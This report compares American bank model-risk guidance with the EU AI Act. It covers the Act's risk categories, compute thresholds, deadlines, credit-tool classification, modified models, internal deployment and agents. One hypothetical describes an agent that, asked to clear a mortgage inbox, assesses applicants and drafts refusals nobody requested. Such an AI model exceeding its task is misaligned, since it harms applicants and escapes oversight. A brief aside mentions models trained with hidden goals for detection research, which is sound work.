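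The OCC's framework also covers outside agents that interact with a bank through its own channels, such as a customer's agent that logs in to the customer's account and moves savings to wherever the interest rate is highest. The bank did not choose the model, write the instructions or approve the purpose, so it has nothing to enter in any of the three registers. It can still limit what any login may do in a day, whether a person or a program is using it.

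## Where does the EU AI Act attach its duties?

The EU AI Act attaches duties to both models and systems. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models because of what the models can do, and on providers of systems built around those models mainly because of what the systems are for. EU legislators made this choice themselves, whereas the American agencies leave each bank to decide whether to count models, systems or uses.

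### From intended use to separate rules for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for models. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose, so a program for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not, even if both used the same technique.

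Basing duties on a system's intended purpose works when the people who build the system know what it is for. The developer of a large language model usually doesn't, because customers may use the same model to write poems, fix code or assess loans. Under the Act's 2021 draft, the developer could have argued that its product had no high-risk purpose. A company that built a loan tool on the model would then have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

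The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to this gap. That December, the member states' governments proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of what it called foundation models. The final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps the original scheme for systems and adds a chapter on general-purpose AI models.

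### The categories and their duties

| Category | Trigger | Who bears the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, with some autonomy | Provider and deployer | Help staff understand AI; in some cases, tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| Prohibited practice | One of nine listed practices, such as social scoring | Anyone who markets or uses the system | Do not do it |
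| High-risk AI system | A listed purpose, or a safety role in certain regulated products | Mainly the provider | Manage risks, check data quality, keep documents and logs, make human oversight possible |
| General-purpose AI model | Ability to do a wide range of tasks; more than 10^23 training operations is a guide | The model's provider | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
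| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The model's provider | All of the model duties above; also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| General-purpose AI system | A system built on a general-purpose model that can serve many purposes | The system's provider | No separate set; the high-risk duties apply if its intended purposes include a listed one |
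| Deployer | Professional use of an AI system | The organisation that uses it | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

The Act imposes few or no duties for most AI systems. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements.

The Act's high-risk category covers two groups of AI systems. The first is AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The second is AI for the purposes listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

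The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent vendors from avoiding the list of high-risk uses by describing their products vaguely. If a vendor presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Banning them in the terms of service would not help if the vendor's sales demonstration shows the assistant assessing a mortgage.

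A system also stays on the high-risk list when a person approves its outputs. In the earlier banking example, a loan officer approves every recommendation from the loan tool. The OCC suggests that American banks could consider this supervision when they rate a tool's risk. The European Commission would still classify the tool as high-risk, because the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems and that oversight does not change the tool's purpose.

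These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission had planned to publish them in February 2026 but released the draft for comment in May. Its help page, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers to them as a draft.

### The two computation thresholds

Since a general-purpose model has no single purpose, the model rules need another trigger. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only a guide, so a model that meets them may not qualify if it can do just one narrow task, while a versatile model trained with less computation may still qualify.

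The higher threshold, 10^25, is in the Act itself. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it. The developer can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

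Developers commonly estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Training then takes about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63 times the lower threshold but 63% of the higher one, so the model is general-purpose but the law does not presume systemic risk. With 24 trillion tokens, the total would be just over 10^25 and the presumption would apply. A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the lower threshold.

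Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. They lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, legislators postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

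- **2 February 2025:** the first eight prohibitions took effect.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for general-purpose models began. Developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Most transparency duties also began, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
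- **2 December 2026:** a ninth prohibition took effect, on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act began with intended use, but for now it has more effect on models. The developer of the model that the Frankfurt bank licenses already has duties that the Commission can enforce. The bank has no high-risk duties yet for the tool that uses this model to assess mortgages, although data protection and consumer credit law apply to it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

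The new dates may still be tight. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Without a standard, the provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality means.

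The model and the loan tool also have different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. When a bank uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, the national authority that supervises the bank normally enforces the Act.

### Matching the banking categories to the EU's

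| Banking category | Closest match in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Entry in the EU database of high-risk systems | The provider makes one entry per system, mostly in public; the bank's inventory is private and covers low-risk models too |
| Approved use | Intended purpose | The provider declares the purpose; under the bank guidance, the bank approves each use after validation |
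| Vendor model | A general-purpose model, or a high-risk system bought from a provider | The vendor has legal duties of its own |
| Excluded tool | Software that is not an AI system, a system with no listed purpose, or an exemption under Article 6(3) | The provider must document and register only the last of these |
| Aggregate risk | No close match | "Systemic risk" sounds similar but concerns large-scale harm from the most capable models |

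The Act differs most from the American approach in how it treats vendors. In the earlier example, fifty American banks bought the same scorecard, and each had to ask the vendor for evidence. Under the Act, the vendor must document and test a high-risk scorecard before selling it. Each European bank still has to check how the scorecard performs on its own customers, but it doesn't have to rely on its bargaining power to get basic information.

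Suppose a bank buys a general assistant and uses it to assess mortgages, although the vendor's materials consistently exclude this use. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a provider. The original vendor normally has to help with documents and technical access. But under the EU's amended text, it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank could then be responsible for documenting a system it cannot examine, so it would be safer to negotiate access before changing the use.

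A bank that relies on one model for forty uses could misread the last row of the table. Its dependence is an aggregate risk for the bank but need not be a systemic risk under the Act, and the model may have been trained with well under 10^25 operations. A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, deals with banks' dependence on technology suppliers.

### A mortgage scorecard in Ohio and Frankfurt

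Suppose two large banks, one in Ohio and one in Frankfurt, each build the same machine-learning scorecard in 2028 to decide individuals' mortgage applications.

The scorecard is a model under the April 2026 American guidance, so the Ohio bank would rate its materiality, then validate and monitor it much like the small-business scorecard described earlier. The bank does not have to file anything with a public register, and examiners cannot criticise the bank merely for skipping validation. Fair lending law applies whether or not the bank calls the scorecard a model.

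The Frankfurt bank is both provider and deployer, because it built the scorecard and uses it under its own name. Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is on the Annex III list, so the scorecard is high-risk. Before first use, the bank must assess the risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data for bias, test accuracy, write the technical documentation and set up logging and human oversight. It then assesses the scorecard's compliance without an outside inspector and registers the scorecard in the EU database. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

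As deployer, the bank must tell applicants that it uses the scorecard in decisions about them. Rejected applicants can generally ask for an explanation of the scorecard's role. The bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Most private companies do not have to do one, but the Act requires it for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

This assessment may look quite different from a bank's usual tiering. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that illustrates the difference. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and do not average the results across rights, so good privacy protection cannot make up for a serious risk of discrimination. In a points system of the kind many banks use for tiering, however, a low score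 on one factor can offset a high score on another.

Legislators did try to avoid making banks do the same work twice. Several provisions let a bank rely on the governance that financial law already requires:

- **Quality management (Article 17):** a bank that follows its existing governance rules satisfies most of this duty. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents.
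- **Documents and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26):** the bank can keep them with the records it holds under financial law.
- **Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26):** the bank satisfies this duty by following its existing governance rules.

The Frankfurt bank could therefore build on its model inventory, approval process and internal audit. It would mainly need to add an analysis of how the scorecard could harm applicants and a way to report serious incidents to authorities. A validation file that only shows how well the scorecard predicts defaults would not be enough.

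If the Frankfurt bank launched the same scorecard in November 2027, it would avoid the high-risk duties until it significantly changed the scorecard's design. The European Union kept this exception for existing systems when it moved the dates. The exception gives banks a reason to launch early and then to put off redesigning a scorecard that has become less accurate. The 2011 American guidance had no similar exception for existing models.

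### Which credit tools are high-risk?

The European Commission's draft draws some fine distinctions between tools that a bank might keep in one inventory.

A tool that only sets the interest rate is not high-risk under the credit-scoring entry, even if it uses a credit score as an input. An integrated system that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate is high-risk. The entry does not cover tools that value a house as collateral, tools that watch existing loans for signs of trouble, or tools whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud.

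The high-risk classification also depends on the type of loan. The entry covers mortgages, ordinary consumer loans and credit card limits, but the Commission does not consider travel loans or premium credit cards essential services. If a bank used the same formula for mortgages and travel loans, only its use for mortgages would make it high-risk.

The small-business scorecard from earlier is harder to classify. The entry does not cover loans to incorporated companies, even when the bank assesses an owner who backs the loan. A sole trader counts as an individual, but the Commission suggests that a system using only business data does not evaluate the person. The scorecard uses bank account history and a credit bureau score, which may mix a sole trader's business and private finances. Whether the entry covers the scorecard could therefore depend on the data it uses for sole traders, who are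 a minority of applicants.

Models for calculating capital raise another difficulty. Under the EU's capital rules, a bank that calculates its capital with its own ratings is also expected to use those ratings in lending decisions, so that it can't keep a more favourable set just for its supervisors. But in the draft, a system that only calculates capital is not high-risk, while one that also scores applicants is.

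The Commission's draft allows a separate credit-scoring system to take the capital model's ratings as an input, in which case only the scoring system is high-risk. This fits poorly with another part of the draft, which treats linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A rating that feeds into a mortgage score seems to do that. The Commission leaves the boundary to case-by-case assessment.

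### Two ways out: "not a model" and Article 6(3)

An American bank could avoid validation by deciding that a tool was not a model. In the EU, Article 6(3) gives providers a way to avoid the high-risk duties for a system whose purpose is on the Annex III list. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting application forms into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
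- **An improvement to finished human work**, such as making the wording of a decision clearer.
- **A check for patterns in past decisions**, if it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- **A preparatory task**, such as indexing files or finding the relevant rules.

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A tool that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" does more than sort them, because the labels involve a judgement, and one that recommends what to do in a particular case does more than prepare for a decision.

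The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. Almost any tool that predicts whether an individual will repay a loan therefore doesn't qualify. A lender might still use the exemption for a tool that flags incomplete mortgage applications.

The Commission also tries to stop providers from splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a loan tool has one module that extracts income figures from payslips, another that summarises an applicant's spending and a third that ranks applicants. The first might qualify for an exemption on its own. If all three shape the loan decision together, the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. Banks used a similar tactic when they validated one "super model" rather than the many models it generated, and the American guidance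 did not address this as directly.

Article 6(3) also leaves a better record than an American bank's decision to call something a tool, which the bank could make internally and outsiders might never hear of. An EU provider must write down its reasons before it markets the system or puts it into service, enter the system in the EU database and give authorities the full assessment on request. If authorities find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can fine the provider.

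The European Union weakened the public part of this record in July 2026. Providers no longer have to publish a short summary of their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Researchers and journalists can still see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought the system met it.

In both regimes, the organisation that would save money by avoiding the duties is the first to decide whether they apply. EU providers can also avoid them without leaving a public record, by deciding that their software is not an AI system or that its intended purpose is not on the list. A business unit that wanted to avoid scrutiny would probably prefer either option to a registered exemption, so authorities that check only the database may miss the most doubtful cases.

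### When is software too simple?

Both the American agencies and EU legislators exclude simple software, but they use different tests. The American test depends on a method's complexity and the theory behind it. The AI Act's test depends mainly on whether the software infers how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules that people wrote.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude things such as ordinary data processing in a spreadsheet, a traditional chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, and a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

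The table returns to the four tools that the earlier comparison of bank rules used, and assumes that the applicants are individuals.

| Tool | US guidance, 2026 | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that adds up loans | Excluded | Not an AI system |
| Rules engine that turns away a third of applicants | Excluded | Unclear; high-risk if it is an AI system |
| Machine-learning scorecard | Model | High-risk AI system |
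| Chatbot that answers customers' questions | Excluded | AI system, with a duty to make clear that it is AI |

The rules engine is hard to classify because the Act's definition also covers some software that does not learn from data. The European Commission includes expert systems, which apply logic to knowledge that specialists have encoded. The engine is probably outside the definition if it only checks each application against 300 fixed rules, but probably inside if it combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, though a rejected applicant would not notice the difference.

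Traditional credit scorecards may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Many banks set the points with logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. The Commission's 2025 guidelines list linear and logistic regression in a passage on optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. On a broad reading, this passage excludes many ordinary credit scorecards, although credit scoring is on the high-risk list. On a narrow reading, it covers only software that speeds up or approximates such methods. An American bank could similarly argue that its scorecard is not "complex".

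If software is not an AI system, none of the Act's rules for systems apply to it, including the prohibitions. By contrast, an American bank whose tool does not count as a model loses some non-binding advice but remains under general supervision.

The two regimes differ most on generative AI. The American agencies left it out of their guidance, while EU legislators added a chapter to the Act on the models behind it.

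### Whose losses count?

The comparison with banking has an important limit. A bank loses money if its model underestimates the risk of a loan, so it has its own reason to find the error, and supervisors mostly need to make sure that it looks hard enough. Supervisors also protect depositors and the wider economy, but the bank usually bears losses first. The AI Act mainly addresses harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

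When a bank uses a scorecard to approve someone who then defaults, the loss appears in its accounts. When it rejects someone who would have repaid, it loses some profit but normally never finds out, because there is no loan to track. Outcomes analysis, one of the strongest tools in bank validation, therefore works much better for mistakes that hurt the bank than for those that hurt applicants. To find wrongful rejections, the bank would have to approve some applicants below the cutoff as a test, or look for data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders.

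The two regimes can also rank the same tools in opposite orders. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model contributed to a loss of billions, but measuring trading risk is not on the Annex III list. Neither is routing share orders, which Knight Capital's software did. The European Commission also leaves out money-laundering monitors, unless a bank uses them to assess creditworthiness too. An AI system that decides whether individuals can have a €500 overdraft is high-risk, though its errors would hardly affect a large bank's results. A bank that used its existing materiality ratings to decide where to apply the Act would start with tools that the Act does not class as high-risk.

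The developer of a general-purpose model has even less at stake in any one decision. If a bank's loan tool gives bad advice, the bank and the applicant bear most of the harm, and the developer might at worst lose a customer. Bank supervisors could leave most validation to the banks partly because the banks stood to lose from bad models, but that reason is weaker for a developer whose model fifty banks use.

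## What falls between the EU's model rules and its system rules?

The AI Act has one set of duties for models and another for systems, but some changes raise risk without clearly giving anyone a new duty under either. The table lists four such cases and compares them with the gaps in the banks' definition of a model.

| Case | Main rule | Responsible party | What may go unexamined | Same blind spot in banking? |
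|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified model | A modifier becomes a provider above about a third of the original training computation | Below that, the original developer for the original model only | Behaviour that a small fine-tune has changed | No |
| Changed purpose | Article 25 | The company that changes the purpose | New uses that spread without a decision | Yes, sound models used beyond their purpose |
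| Use inside the developer | Articles 2(6) and 2(8), and Recital 97 | The developer, if the Act applies | Months of use before release | No |
| Agent | Model rules and system rules together | The model's developer and the system's provider | Permissions, instructions and linked actions | Yes, software that estimates nothing and models that interact |

### Modified models

The preamble to the AI Act says that companies can modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't say how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than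 a third as much computation as training the original.

Take the model from the earlier calculation, with 70 billion parameters and 6.3 × 10^24 training operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the Frankfurt bank has its own copy of this model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 old loan files of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total:

6 × 70 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10^19 operations

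This is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so the bank would need 5 billion files of the same length to reach it. But 50,000 files could be enough to teach the model to copy the bank's past decisions, including any habit its loan officers had of refusing people from certain neighbourhoods.

If the bank doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For the bank's model, the fixed threshold is 1/63 of the real one but still about 1,600 times the computation the bank used.

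The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more computation if the model is larger. As a result, companies can use the most computation to modify the largest models without becoming providers. A company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that took 10^26 to train and stay below the threshold of a third, even though that is three times the amount at which the law presumes systemic risk in a new model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking. The threshold is also only indicative, so the Commission could presumably treat a modification below it as significant.

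Below the threshold, nobody counts as the provider of the modified model. How much this matters depends on the system around it. From December 2027, the high-risk duties will require the Frankfurt bank to test its loan tool, however it changed the parameters. But if another company fine-tunes the same model into a companion app and removes its safety refusals in the process, the Act doesn't require anyone to test the changed model before release. The company must only tell users they are talking to AI and avoid the prohibited practices. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, advises companies that stay below the threshold to record why their changes fall below it.

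A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, such as the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification of this size will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment.

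The Commission treats changes by the original developer differently, counting every version the developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if a version is heavily changed and sold under a new name. The Commission says it is currently hard to specify which modifications should matter, and that this approach gives developers legal certainty. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

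This approach can also delay compliance. A version released in December 2026 can still fall under the August 2027 deadline for older models if it comes from the same pre-training run as one of them. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because developers often keep training details secret.

It can even be unclear who made a change. If the bank fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer keeps control of the parameters. The Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model.

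### Should the test measure behaviour instead?

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They propose comparing how the original and modified models behave. One method compares how capable the two models are at different kinds of task, and another compares their individual answers.

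The second method can reveal changes that don't show up in averages. Suppose the bank tests both versions of its model on 1,000 past applications, and each version wrongly recommends approval or refusal in 100 cases. Both are 90% accurate. But if they make their mistakes on entirely different applications, 200 applicants would get a different recommendation after the fine-tune.

Because such testing takes a lot of work, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using simpler measures instead, such as the fine-tuning method or the amount of data, once experiments have shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. They set no thresholds because they consider that a legal and policy decision. They also leave open how far to consider parts of the system outside the model. A regulator could not yet apply their test, but a company can check the one-third test with a short calculation.

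*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several other triggers. For example, a rule could apply to any company that alters a model's safety features, and so would cover the companion app. But a list of regulated techniques can become outdated when developers find new ways to make a model more dangerous. A company can avoid a threshold based on data or computation by stopping just below it. Company size is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk.

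A rule on safety features would probably be the most useful addition to the one-third test, because it covers a clear danger that takes very little computation to create. It would still be hard to apply to companies that weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for something else.

Bank supervisors did not have this gap. Under the 2011 American guidance, banks were supposed to validate a model again after any material change, regardless of how much computation the change took. Banks could argue about what was material, but that depended on the change's effect, whereas the Commission's figure measures the computation used to make the change.

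### Changed purpose

Under Article 25, a company that leaves the model alone still becomes a system's provider if it puts the system to a new use that makes it high-risk, as the bank in an earlier example did when it used a general assistant for mortgages. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines both situations. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

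Suppose the bank gives the same assistant to all staff, although the vendor excludes its use for lending decisions. Mortgage officers might ask it to do several things.

| Request | Does the bank become the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|
| Correct the grammar in a finished refusal letter | Almost certainly not |
| Summarise an applicant's payslips and bank statements | Unclear |
| Compare the finances of six applicants | Unclear, but more likely |
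| Recommend which applicants to approve | Yes, if the bank adopts this use |

CERRE describes a very similar problem in hiring. Human resources staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and some also ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to the high-risk purpose. If authorities accept a loose connection, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems. If they require a close one, an assistant could strongly influence who gets a job without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

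The case is easier when a company builds a dedicated CV-ranking tool on the same assistant, because the company clearly intends a high-risk use. The bank's own loan tool is similar, since the bank designed it to assess mortgages.

Classifying systems by their stated purpose works well when somebody decides on that purpose and writes it down, but the mortgage officers may never do so. One officer starts summarising payslips in January, colleagues copy the habit, and by June every file has a summary. CERRE wants the Commission to explain when such everyday use brings a system under the high-risk rules.

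Some drift of this kind, such as the credit committee's growing reliance on AI summaries of companies' annual reports, will never trigger Article 25. The high-risk entry for credit scoring covers only the scoring of individuals, so the bank would not become a provider however much the committee relied on the summaries.

Changes to a system that is already high-risk are easier to judge, because authorities can compare the new version with the provider's original assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. For example, a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a mortgage tool with a newer one may not need a new assessment if the original allowed for such replacements within stated limits.

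This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A long series of small updates could also turn a system into something quite different without any single update being substantial. CERRE suggests the Commission could consider periodic checks for this, but warns that they would raise companies' costs.

Article 25 is clearer about who is responsible than about who must inform whom. According to CERRE, a company that modifies someone else's system does not seem to have a direct duty to inform the original provider. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), an earlier CERRE paper, found that the developer of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has no duty to monitor it after release. It also found that the Act doesn't require this developer and the companies that build on the model to share information about serious incidents with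 each other.

Suppose fifty banks build loan tools on the same model, and one bank discovers that the model misreads payslips from a certain country. That bank might have to report the problem to an authority, but the developer and the other banks might not hear about it.

The changed-purpose problem closely resembles the banks' misuse of sound models. EU legislators went further than American bank supervisors by attaching binding duties to a change of purpose, but both approaches depend on someone first noticing the new use.

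### Models used only by their developer

AI developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025). In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers such use and considers the question still open.

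The EU's rules for systems apply when a provider puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. The rules for general-purpose models apply only when a provider places a model "on the market". On a simple reading, a developer could therefore use a model internally for years without being subject to any of the duties for models.

Pistillo finds this reading unpersuasive. A developer that wants a model to write code or run experiments will normally build it into a system with tools and access to data. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The duties for models would then apply even if nobody outside the company used the system.

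In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats a model as being on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 exempts an organisation's use of its own model for other purely internal processes. CERRE notes that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, which are the main concern here.

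The exemption would probably also cover the Frankfurt bank if it modified a model heavily enough to cross the one-third threshold but used the result only to sort internal mail. If the bank later used the same model to decide which customers' complaints to answer first, the model might become essential to a service, even though the bank had not changed it further or supplied it to anyone.

There are two exemptions for research:

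- **Article 2(6)** covers models and systems that someone develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- **Article 2(8)** covers research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo reads Articles 2(6) and 2(8) narrowly. On this reading, Article 2(8) covers work such as trying out different designs but stops applying once the developer starts using the finished system internally. Article 2(6) can cover a system in use, but only if the system's sole purpose is science. The Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either.

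Pistillo explains the difference by borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can include full-scale production. By analogy, Article 2(6) would cover a small model that researchers train to have a hidden goal so that they can practise detecting it, but not a model that a developer uses to improve the training of its next product.

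The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Some scientific projects, such as CERN's particle collider, are enormous, and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a commercial product. EU data protection law also describes scientific research more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, so a developer could cite it to argue for a wider exemption. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions.

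It is also unclear whether the Act applies when a developer uses a model only outside the EU, for example at its offices in California. Pistillo suggests that it could still apply if the developer shares the system's output, such as research results, with its staff in the EU. But the provision on output refers to AI systems and does not mention models.

It is also unclear when testing with outsiders ends the research phase. CERRE cites developers that put unreleased models on public comparison websites or offer previews to selected customers. The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, but none for general-purpose models.

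If a developer's internal use is exempt, its most capable model could help design a successor for months before anyone outside the company had a legal right to ask about the risks. California's law addresses this more directly by requiring large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use.

This gap has no close match in banking. Banks use most of their models only in-house, and supervisors applied their guidance to the bank that used a model, whether or not anyone had sold the model. EU legislators, by contrast, based the AI Act on product safety law, which mainly concerns goods that companies supply to others.

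### Agents

The European Commission applies both sets of rules to AI agents, because they are systems that typically contain a general-purpose model. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can also count toward designating it as having systemic risk. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

The bank's refund agent shows what this approach can leave out. The developer has duties for the model inside it. The bank is the agent's provider, but paying refunds is not on the high-risk list, so the bank mainly has to tell customers they are dealing with AI. The Act does not require anyone to examine the agent's instructions, fee table or $200 payment limit. The bank could raise the limit to $2,000 without taking on a new duty under the Act, although its ordinary supervisors could still object.

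Meyers and colleagues argue that agents do not fit neatly into either of the Act's categories, because they work across changing tasks and much of their risk depends on how a company deploys them. The more specific problem CERRE identifies in its 2026 paper is that Article 25 suits cases where somebody chooses a new purpose, whereas an agent can take on a high-risk task as part of a broader one.

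Suppose an employee asks an agent with access to email and loan files to clear the backlog in the mortgage inbox. The agent estimates which applicants are unlikely to repay and drafts refusals for them, although the employee did not ask for a credit assessment.

If the vendor advertised the agent as suitable for almost anything, the vendor may be responsible, because lending would count as one of the agent's intended purposes under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. If the vendor consistently excluded lending, the bank is more likely to be responsible, since it gave the agent access to the loan files. But the bank could reply that it never changed the agent's purpose.

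According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. Covering these agents does not settle who is responsible when neither the vendor nor the bank intended the result.

Risks can also arise between systems from different companies. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first vendor then updates the scoring system to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as planned in its original assessment.

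The scores now have a slightly different meaning, but the ward system still interprets them the old way. If a patient who used to count as high-risk now counts as low-risk, the alarm will sound only after a larger change in the patient's condition. The alarms may become less reliable even though their vendor changed nothing. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so it is unclear who, if anyone, must reassess the combination. The vendors must monitor their high-risk systems after sale and may discover the problem that way, but perhaps only after the alarms have missed some patients.

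Both examples repeat problems from finance. The refund agent's limit is a safeguard outside the model, like the automatic account limit that Knight Capital lacked. The hospital's systems, like the trading programs in the flash crash, can each work as designed and still cause harm together.

### System-level safeguards in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice narrows some of these gaps. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code after consulting companies and others. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the rules for models. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

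The duties in this chapter depend on the model, but many of the safeguards belong to the system around it. The Code's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, giving users access in stages, and offering other companies tools to reduce risks in their own products. For agents, they include ways to identify the model involved and monitor incidents. Developers should also test a model with tools like those it will have in practice. If customers will use a model to write and run software, for example, testers should let it run software too. The European Commission cites several of these provisions to show that the model rules take account of agents.

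The Code also addresses internal use, at least for models the Act covers. Pistillo quotes provisions under which developers assess risks throughout a model's life and continue to develop or use it only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. Developers also report how they have used the model, including to build or evaluate other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

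A developer can't use these safeguards to argue that its model has no systemic risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and tells the Commission that its filters block every dangerous request. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it would not accept this as a reason to reclassify the model. It would instead count the filters toward the developer's duty to reduce the risk.

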